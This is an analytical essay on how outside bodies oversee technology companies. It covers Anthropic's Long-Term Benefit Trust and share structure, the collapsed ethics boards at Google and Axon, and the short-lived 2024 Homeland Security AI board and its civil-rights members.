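Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. The legal form does not require directors to act on those interests, and Anthropic acknowledges that it makes them directly accountable only to stockholders.

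Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. The Trust has places for five trustees, who hold no equity in the company. It owns Class T stock, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who had worked on the Trust's design, describes a plan for the number of directors it elects to grow over time. That number is now four of seven.

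Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its governance to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on October 26, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
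| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The Anthropic founders' single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. It lapses only after their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If a majority of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes split the same way as those of the Class A holders.

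Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own about 10%, and they control just over half of the general vote. At a valuation of $2 trillion, each founder's holding would be worth about $28 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $5.7 billion.

The Trust's majority of four seats out of seven is weaker than it looks. One of the four requires additional approval, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, so the Trust can fill only three entirely on its own. Another of those four seats had been empty since May, as loops (2026) noted on October 7 in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Amodei, the chief executive, would normally have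 broken a tie between them, for example over whether to delay a model.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy either (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another company official ordinarily decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must both approve the assessment, but only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This veto is valuable because that argument is close to Anthropic's original reason for building frontier AI.

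### How trustees join, leave and lose their power

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic. No outside group can nominate a trustee. This protects the Trust from a hostile investor, but it also lets a small group keep choosing its own members, with advice from the company it oversees.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar, who had co-led California's working group on frontier models, was a trustee until he took an executive post at Anthropic in August 2026. His move shows how close the Trust and the company can get. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it, and a waiting period of a year or two before trustees can take such jobs would weaken that incentive.

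Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, became an Anthropic trustee in October. He had advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI until that month and had helped it get access to Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He is therefore a former customer of Anthropic, which is a much smaller concern.

Stockholders have always had some way to change the arrangement. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of them could alter the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would rise over time. Anthropic did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell how secure the Trust was. Under the new terms, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

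Altman and his staff had to threaten to destroy OpenAI to defeat its board, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat the Trust with a vote. A vote is more orderly, but it leaves the Trust weakest when leaders and employees agree and the overseers object, as happened at OpenAI.

The Trust's trustees, the company and the founders can go to court to enforce the trust agreement. Other investors can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case, as Sharma explains. If those shares made up half of a $2 trillion company, a tenth of them would cost $100 billion. Customers, workers and the general public cannot enforce the agreement. OpenAI's critics could at least appeal to two elected attorneys general with authority over its nonprofit.

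### What Anthropic tells investors

The S-1 is a useful check on Anthropic's public statements because companies are liable to investors for serious errors and omissions in these filings, which is the kind of penalty for misreporting that Kartik describes.

That penalty also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's risk disclosures run to more than 90 pages and include "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The warning is consistent with what Amodei has said for years, but it adds little evidence of his sincerity, because a company is more likely to be sued for leaving out a danger than for including one. The warnings also aren't written for the people who would suffer most. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI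 companies should produce a second prospectus about the harms to everyone else.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This counts somewhat against the theory that Anthropic's campaign for regulation is purely commercial, since the company is telling investors that the campaign may lose them money. It doesn't rule the theory out, because a company can take a political risk in the hope of a larger gain.

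Anthropic also tells investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. As an example of giving up money, it says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety, according to a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The amount it gave up is hard to measure because focusing on text and code also turned out to be very good for its business.

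The passages that least fit Anthropic's public image are more informative. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concluded that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later Anthropic went slightly further, with its 14-day wait and its postponed training run. Still, officials who had read only Amodei's September essay on pacing would have had a rosier picture of the company than the S-1 gave investors.

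### Who sits on the boards

The table lists each person under one main background. OpenAI's column shows the foundation's board at the end of 2025, after the economist Larry Summers resigned.

| Background | OpenAI Foundation directors, end of 2025 | Anthropic directors, October 2026 | Anthropic trustees, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive of the company | Sam Altman | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | None |
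| Executive from elsewhere | Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell | None |
| Investor | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yasmin Razavi | None |
| National security | Paul Nakasone | None | Richard Fontaine |
| Medicine or global health | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Vas Narasimhan | Neil Buddy Shah |
| Science or AI research | Zico Kolter | None | Christopher Stubbs |
| Economics | None | None | Ben Bernanke |
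| Law | Nicole Seligman | None | None |
| Civil rights, labour or consumer groups | None | None | None |

Ten of these 18 people became known for their work in business or investment, counting Narasimhan, a doctor who runs the drug company Novartis. The trustees come from other fields. Shah runs a global health organisation, Fontaine runs a security think tank, and Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve.

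No one on the list comes from a civil-rights organisation, a trade union or a consumer group. The list also includes none of the artists and writers whose work trained the models, and no one from disabled people's organisations, although employers and public agencies may use the models to make decisions about their members. Shah's organisation works in poorer countries, which gives him knowledge the others may lack, but people in those countries did not choose him to speak for them.

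OpenAI did consult someone from these groups. In 2025 it appointed the labour and civil-rights leader Dolores Huerta to a commission on its nonprofit's future work. The commission could only advise, so she had no vote on OpenAI's products or its chief executive.

A civil-rights representative among Anthropic's trustees would have only one vote in five on who fills most of the board, but would also have access to the people who hold the other four. Anthropic has not strictly required trustees to understand catastrophic risk, although a lack of that expertise is the usual objection to such an appointment. Bernanke joined for his knowledge of economics, and none of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, as Paul Christiano, one of the original five, did. Mowshowitz therefore describes the Trust as a good governance body and not a safety body. It could use both governance and safety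 members, and it had a vacancy in October.

### The case that the structures bind

The best argument for both arrangements is that investors cannot end them simply by voting. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting Anthropic stock, and Amazon has agreed to keep its stake below 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Public shareholders who wanted Anthropic to take fewer precautions could not replace any director without the founders' agreement. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI does not let it choose the directors.

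Some critics think such boards constrain companies too much. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 the brand announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states responded by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever investments. One critic complained to Fortune that the board's members could do as much damage as they liked and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

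The same case also supports the opposite view. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee over the board's objections, and the ice cream stayed on sale. Unilever controlled the assets, so it didn't need to remove the board.

### The case that they cannot hold out against large investors

AI companies need a great deal of money, and their investors can attach conditions to it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, Rijo reports. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether delaying a new model by three months would forfeit any of the money. A director who voted for a delay without knowing whether the company could afford it would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023.

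Anthropic could probably survive a short pause. Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so losing that revenue would use up about 13% of those funds. A long pause would be harder because the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

Investors are only part of the problem, though. Officials who doubt what Amodei tells them worry mainly that he may be wrong or self-interested, and much less that shareholders will force his decisions. Anthropic's structure protects well against shareholder pressure but poorly against its founders, because it makes them very hard to remove from control. The structure therefore makes it more credible that Amodei will keep his promises under outside pressure, but it does little to hold him to them if he changes his own mind.

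Neither company's overseers have clear authority over lobbying. OpenAI's committee can halt a model, but its safety powers do not cover Brockman's political donations or what the company asks of Congress. Anthropic's trustees can advise management on anything, and they can speak publicly through the commentary that closes the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which lists safety practices "backstopped by law" among Anthropic's goals. In the next edition, the trustees could say whether they saw the draft federal bill before Congress did and what they thought of it.

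### Evidence that would settle the question

A long period in which a board never intervenes proves little, because the board may be powerless or managers may be taking care not to provoke it. Suppose an outsider thinks a board is equally likely to be effective or powerless, and that an effective board would publicly overrule management in one year out of five. After three years without a public case, the chance that the board is effective falls from 50% to about 34%, which is far from conclusive. The evidence is even weaker if the board settles its disputes with management in private.

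It would be much more informative if the overseers even once stopped something that management wanted, at a cost investors noticed, and the company obeyed. It would also matter what happened to the overseers afterwards, because if the directors who objected were gone within a year, as at OpenAI, their successors would learn to keep quiet.

Sharma suggests checks that outsiders could make before a crisis. A company can name who may order a pause and who may override it, record the reasons for any override before the release, and have its finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could also publish the revenue targets in its funding contracts, or at least confirm that a safety delay would not count as missing them.

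Another sign is how quickly a company fills board seats. Anthropic had gone more than four months without replacing a director whose vote could have kept Amodei from deciding tied votes. A company that wanted its overseers to be able to outvote its chief executive would treat that vacancy as urgent.

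## Company ethics boards that collapsed: Google in 2019 and Axon in 2022

The outsiders on the ethics boards of Google and Axon could only give advice, unlike the directors and trustees at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's board lasted nine days. The board at Axon, which makes the Taser and is the leading US supplier of police body cameras, lasted four years. It won a promise to keep face recognition off the company's cameras, but most of its members resigned after Axon announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers.

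### Google's external council

Google published AI principles in 2018 after a backlash over its work on Project Maven, a US military AI programme. According to 9to5Google (2019), a "responsible innovation team" made initial assessments under the principles, while senior experts and executives handled the hardest questions. All of them worked for Google or its parent company.

In March 2019 Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to hear from outsiders. Google executive Kent Walker announced its eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). They would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary.

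Five members were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI ethics specialist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Dyan Gibbens ran an automation and drone company. William Burns, a retired diplomat, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Kay Coles James led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google's (2019) biography of James describes her long career in federal, state and local government but mentions no work on AI. Nobody on the council came from a civil-rights organisation, although fairness was on its agenda.

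On April 1 a group of employees called Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter asking Google to remove James. They described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Business Insider reported that James had called transgender women "biological males". It also reported that Acquisti had already resigned, saying the council was not "the right forum" for him to do this work.

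MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported almost a thousand signatures, including some from academics and others outside Google. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 Google employees. Google ended the council on April 4, before it had published anything. Walker wrote that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

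### Whether a member's politics should disqualify them

The employees based their case on what the council would discuss. In the passage that Common Dreams (2019) quotes, they argued that AI does most harm to people who already face discrimination. Their examples included systems that fail to recognise trans people and tools that help governments profile immigrants. On this view, someone who rejects trans people's account of who they are cannot fairly judge whether a system that misclassifies them harms them. They also thought that Google endorsed James's views by appointing her, and they wanted the company to put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions.

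According to the employees' letter, which Boing Boing (2019) reproduced in part, the person who had taken credit for choosing James defended the appointment by saying she brought "diversity of thought". The letter calls this a misuse of the language of diversity, but there is a serious argument for including conservatives. They make up a large share of Google's users, and they elect many of the legislators who write laws on AI. If a council leaves them out, they have reason to see its advice as partisan. Many elected Republicans shared Heritage's views on gender and immigration, so a rule against those views would have excluded much of the conservative movement. James would also have been one of eight members, and the council could only advise.

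Both arguments treat a seat as a form of recognition. A seat also affects the quality of the advice, and Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that what a member knows and where they disagree with the company matter more for that. James's views on gender gave her no particular reason to challenge Google's commercial interest in AI. A conservative who distrusted government surveillance might have done so over facial recognition, since police use of live facial recognition in public has been unpopular across the political spectrum.

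The council's claim to legitimacy was also weak. Walker wrote that members spoke for themselves, not their institutions, so James could not commit Heritage to anything, let alone conservatives in general. Walker's announcement did not explain how Google had chosen the members.

The employees' test also has a weakness, because somebody must decide which views disqualify a member. At Google, managers or staff would have decided, and the public had chosen neither. A conservative administration could use a similar test to keep civil-rights advocates off a government board. A narrower rule would exclude people only if their stated position prevents them from weighing a harm the board must assess. That rule would still have counted against James, because fairness was part of the council's core work, but it would not have excluded people simply for being conservative.

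Google had given a seat to only one side of the dispute over trans and immigrant rights. Adding a civil-rights representative would have corrected that imbalance. It probably would not have satisfied the employees who saw James's seat as an endorsement, but it would have made the appeal to diversity of thought much more believable.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon created its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on products, not to approve them. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists 11 members, including lawyers, technologists, people with backgrounds in policing and civil-rights enforcement, and "at least one member from affected communities". The board admitted that it was less diverse than it should be.

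Axon had invited people from civil-liberties and racial-justice groups, but most declined. In April 2018, 42 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to the new board. They called live face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical, and argued that the board would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central place to the views of people from the most heavily policed communities, including survivors of imprisonment and police violence.

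Some of those who declined also disliked the board's confidentiality agreements. Members had to keep a product's details secret until it was public, and permanently if Axon never brought it to market. They thought this was a fair exchange for candid answers, and said Axon had never refused them information. But the rule hides some of the board's influence, because outsiders would not normally hear about a product that members had persuaded Axon to drop.

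Axon paid each board member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, for a yearly total of up to $15,000. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member. These payments create a conflict of interest, but a small one compared with the conflict created by a founder's shares, and the board disclosed the payments. Some members declined the money or gave it to charity.

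### The 2019 advice on face recognition

The board examined three possible uses of face recognition on body cameras: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a most-wanted list. All three were more complicated than they first seemed. For example, asking for the driver's consent would be a weak safeguard, because people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

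The board also distrusted claims that a system was "99% accurate". Suppose cameras scan 10,000 faces, ten of which belong to people on a watch list, and the system is right 99% of the time whether or not a person is on the list. It would correctly flag about ten people and wrongly flag about 100, so about ten in eleven alerts would be false. The board wanted companies to report false matches and missed matches separately. A false match may be tolerable in a search for a missing person, but in a search for a violent fugitive it could lead an officer to treat an innocent person as dangerous.

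Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and that it worked less well on people of colour, women and young people. The board asked the company to commit to not developing face-matching products and to respond publicly. Axon agreed on June 27, 2019. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said the technology "raises serious ethical concerns", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

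By following this advice, Axon gave up only possible future sales, not a finished product. The company had told the board that nobody there was building face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not support continuous scanning throughout a shift. The board also influenced Axon's decisions to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to support legislation on licence-plate readers, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

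### The 2022 resignations

In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board considered a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would use it only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun, so it could have saved lives. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls the trial would need and began writing a public report.

Without waiting for the report, Axon announced on June 2, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with cameras streaming live video. For years, the board had warned Axon against live surveillance. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board before going public, as the company's operating principles required.

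Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). But the board's report would have informed the same debate and included the objections.

Nine members resigned on June 6, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner", and Axon halted the project. Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign*, says the board had 13 members, but The Markup's figure of 12 matches the number of votes. If 12 is right, at least one of the nine had voted for the trial. That person could accept a Taser drone in some circumstances, but not the larger plan or the way Axon had announced it. By September 2023, however, Axon had bought a company that makes drones for the military.

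### What replaced the two boards

Later in 2022 Axon set up a new body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* listed 15 members in late 2024, eight in the United States and seven in Britain. Two had been in prison, one had lost a son to gun violence, and another was a civil-rights litigator. This membership is much closer to what the 42 organisations had asked for in 2018.

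The new council seems to have less technical expertise. Several members study policing or the social effects of technology, but none has a listed background in computer science, so they may find it harder to challenge Axon's claims about how well a system works. The council also reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year.

In December 2025 Axon started testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had become much more accurate and that the trial was research, not a launch. He said Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but did not say what it had advised. About 50 officers took part, using watch lists of roughly 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press story published by Sentinel Colorado. The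 officers would not see any matches, which the police planned to analyse later at the station.

The old board had wanted face recognition to work equally well across races and genders before Axon considered using it. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman said the company should publish its evaluations, and that elected officials should debate the technology before police adopt it. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the Edmonton police's trial lacked approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

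Axon could present its return to face recognition as consistent with the 2019 advice because the board had said "not currently", whereas the 42 organisations had said never. A conditional recommendation is easier for a company to accept, but someone independent needs to judge when the company has met the conditions. After the resignations, Axon largely made that judgement itself.

Axon still had its new council in October 2026 and cited it when announcing the Body 5 camera (Axon, 2026). The camera's advertised features include AI alerts about possible conflicts but not face recognition. Google said in 2019 that it would "find different ways of getting outside opinions". Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a voluntary safety policy, but that is not the same as giving outsiders a seat on a board.

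### The influence of public advice

Google's council collapsed over who sat on it, and a better selection process might have saved it. Axon's board collapsed over the limits of its power to stop the company. Its members had relevant knowledge, access to the company's engineers and a written promise that Axon would consult them, but they had no way to enforce that promise, so better selection would not have saved the board.

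Axon's board had the most influence when its advice was public. After the board published its report on face recognition, Axon publicly promised to follow it and kept the technology off its cameras for more than six years. The board's vote on the drone trial was still private when Axon announced its larger plan a few weeks later. When nine members then published their reasons for leaving, the company halted the project. Three episodes are not much evidence, and Axon faced other pressure each time. The Associated Press partly credits civil-liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice for the pause on face recognition.

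Critics can also cite published advice after the people who gave it have left. In 2025 the digital-rights group EFF and a critic writing in the Edmonton Journal both cited the 2019 findings against Axon, which they could not have done if the findings had been confidential. Smith had to explain publicly what had changed.

A mass resignation attracts even more attention, but members can do it only once. The nine who left Axon's board also gave up their early look at its products, which they had valued because it let them warn legislators and the public. By the time of the Edmonton trial, Friedman was asking for Axon's test results as an outsider.

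## The Homeland Security AI board of 2024 and its civil-rights members

Axon struggled to recruit civil-rights groups to its first ethics board, but two leaders of such groups joined the AI board that the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also joined it. The board could only advise, and it lasted less than eleven months.

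### Creation and legal status

President Joe Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to create the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in his executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) called for AI experts from the private sector, academia and government, "as appropriate", and did not mention civil-rights groups. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, said he was personally involved in choosing the members, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*.

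Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the board's 22 members on April 26, 2024. They would meet quarterly and advise on AI in critical infrastructure, which covers 16 sectors, including energy, transport, agriculture and defence. They could advise on attacks that use AI and on failures of AI systems that run a pipeline or a power grid. They had no say over whether a developer could release a model.

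The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) records that Mayorkas exempted the board from the whole Federal Advisory Committee Act because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". The Act's rules on balanced membership, open meetings and published papers therefore didn't apply, though the department still promised "a balanced membership".

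All the members served as representatives of their sectors, so they avoided the financial scrutiny that special government employees face. The Act also did not require the board to include other members who would offset their bias.

Some secrecy was reasonable, since a power company is unlikely to describe its weak points at a public meeting. But the Act already lets an agency close a meeting for specific legal reasons, so the department could probably have protected those discussions without also giving up the balance requirement.

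### The 22 members

SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reproduces the department's own list:

| Background | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of technology companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) | 10 |
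| Chief executives of other companies | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) | 3 |
| Public officials | Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House science office) | 3 |
| Civil-rights organisations | Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | 2 |
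| Other civil society and academia | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) | 4 |

Company chiefs held 13 of the board's 22 seats (59%), and the civil-rights representatives Hewitt and Wiley held two (9%). Givens could count as a third civil-rights representative because her organisation defends people's rights online, which would raise the civil-rights share to 14%.

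Mayorkas left out Meta and Elon Musk's companies X and xAI. He told FedScoop that social media was "a discrete line of endeavor" outside the board's main concern. That explains X's absence, but Meta and xAI also developed AI models and had released some for anyone to download. Hugging Face and Databricks, which promote open models, had no seat either (Goldman, 2024, *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "We were snubbed."

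The department named power grid operators and internet service providers among those the board would help, but no electric utility, hospital, bank or trade union had a seat. The board also had no member from an outside organisation devoted to catastrophic risks from AI, so the members best known for warning about those risks were Altman and Amodei, whose companies sold the technology.

### Sellers advising on their own product

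Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the large technology companies, wrote that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, told ITPro in *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that companies that keep their models private have an incentive to advise against open models for "safety reasons", since this would help their own sales.

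Mayorkas said he was unconcerned about the executives. "They understand the mission of this board," he told the Wall Street Journal, adding that the mission was not about business development. This is a weak reply to concerns about conflicts of interest, because an executive can understand the mission and still prefer the answer that sells more software.

The board's subject, AI in infrastructure, gave Mayorkas a better argument. He wanted practical solutions instead of theory, and told reporters it was "very important to bring key developers" of the technology onto the board (Shepardson, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*, Reuters). An airline that wants to know how an AI scheduling system fails has to ask the people who built it. Goldman also accepted that such a board needed input from the companies supplying the AI.

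The members from outside the technology industry could also offset some of the sellers' bias. If an AI system misjudged demand and blacked out a city, the developer would want the power company to bear the loss, while the power company would want the developer to share it and to have disclosed the system's limits beforehand. A buyer has the motive and some of the knowledge to challenge a seller on such questions. But the board had only three chief executives from outside the technology industry and ten from within it. Buyers and sellers might also both prefer voluntary guidance to binding rules.

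The ten sellers were not fully independent of each other. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. These companies competed for customers, but several of them would have leaned the same way on a question such as whether the government should restrict open models. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, each additional adviser with that leaning added little.

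### Civil rights at the first meeting

The board first met on May 6, 2024. Most of what is publicly known about the discussion came from Mayorkas, who described it the next day at a security conference in San Francisco. GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reported that members had told him the civil-rights implications of AI "really are part and parcel of safety". The Record's *Mayorkas* reported that several had warned that AI could perpetuate implicit bias.

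They were talking partly about the department itself, which polices the border, enforces immigration law and had dozens of uses for AI, including handling hurricane damage claims and training immigration officers. Members were advising an agency whose use of AI could violate people's rights, and its head chaired their meetings and could dismiss them.

Mayorkas usefully committed himself to treating discrimination as a safety problem by repeating the point in public. But he did not say which members had raised it or whether any of the executives had disagreed. Without the Act's duty to publish minutes, outsiders had little way to tell whether the board had agreed on the point or only listened to it politely.

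### The November 2024 framework

The board's main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which the department wrote in consultation with the board. Mayorkas released it on November 14, 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The framework covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of those systems.

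The framework assigns responsibilities to five groups. The examples below come from summaries by two law firms, Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster (2025), and from Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

| Group | Safety and security | Rights and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Scan for vulnerabilities; keep backup plans | Encrypt personal data used in training |
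| AI developers | Identify risky capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences; test reliability | Test for bias; respect people's legal rights and privacy choices |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Involve people in decisions that could do serious harm | Be open about how they use AI to provide services |
| Civil society | Work with developers on practical standards | Propose values and safeguards that protect civil rights |
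| Public sector | Use law and regulation to advance AI standards | Avoid discriminatory uses of AI; do not fund discriminatory technologies |

These responsibilities are all voluntary. Morrison Foerster contrasts them with the EU's AI Act, which places legal requirements on AI systems used in critical infrastructure. Ignoring the framework broke no US law, although developers were still subject to other existing laws, such as those on discrimination.

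Several of the recommendations to developers would be demanding if companies followed them strictly. Developers should support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure or consumers. They should also give customers enough information to assess the risks themselves, which buyers want but sellers might prefer to avoid. Other wording is softer, such as the recommendation that developers identify AI-generated content where this is "technically feasible and commercially reasonable", which leaves them to decide what they can afford.

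Neither law firm mentions a recommendation against open models, which Thacker had feared. Both give only examples of the recommendations, but they would probably have mentioned one that divisive. The sellers' influence is easier to see in the framework's status than in its contents. Mayorkas said that industry had been "intensely engaged" and "very, very helpful" in making the guidelines practical. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*, the department described the framework as written "by and for" the companies in the AI supply chain, along with civil society and the public sector. Companies that write their own guidance may produce something useful, but they are unlikely to propose penalties for themselves.

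Mayorkas also said that all 23 members of the board supported the framework. (The April list had 22, so he may have been counting himself.) The civil-rights leaders' support is some evidence that the framework addressed discrimination, since they could have refused to endorse it otherwise. The executives' support is weaker evidence of good intentions, because they could endorse the framework and later drop any part that became expensive.

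It is unclear how much of the framework's language on rights came from Hewitt and Wiley. The Biden administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights two years earlier, and the framework was meant to complement it. In March 2024, before the board existed, the department issued a plan for its own use of AI in which it promised to protect privacy and civil rights. The administration's staff would probably have written something about discrimination even without a civil-rights representative on the board. Hewitt and Wiley may have made that language more specific, but confirming this would require drafts or minutes.

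### The end of the board

In November 2024, when asked what the next administration would do, Mayorkas said he hoped the board would continue and that the framework "will endure". Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The same day, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees.

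Huffman's memo cited the misuse of resources and the need to put national security first. A spokesperson said the department would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas" against its security mission, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Dismissed members could reapply. A letter to Huffman's successor, Kristi Noem, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), accepted every president's right to choose advisers but called the sudden dismissals "brash and shortsighted".

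The department formally ended the AI board on March 12, 2025, along with several other committees. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites Trump's February order to reduce the federal bureaucracy. Members had served on the board for just under nine months.

The board's members had little protection, because Mayorkas had created their seats at his own discretion and his successor could abolish them in the same way. The dismissals also removed cybersecurity experts and chief executives, so they are not evidence that the civil-rights seats caused the board's end. But civil-rights organisations lost more than the companies did. Nvidia and Microsoft can meet senior officials without a seat on a board, while a civil-rights organisation that the new administration disagreed with had fewer other ways to reach them.

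### Why give civil-rights groups a seat

When she joined, Wiley said it was "critical to have a civil rights perspective" on any board responsible for AI in infrastructure, because infrastructure determines whether everyone has equal access to information, goods and services. Her argument is partly about knowledge, since people who represent the victims of a faulty system often know about failures its makers have not looked for.

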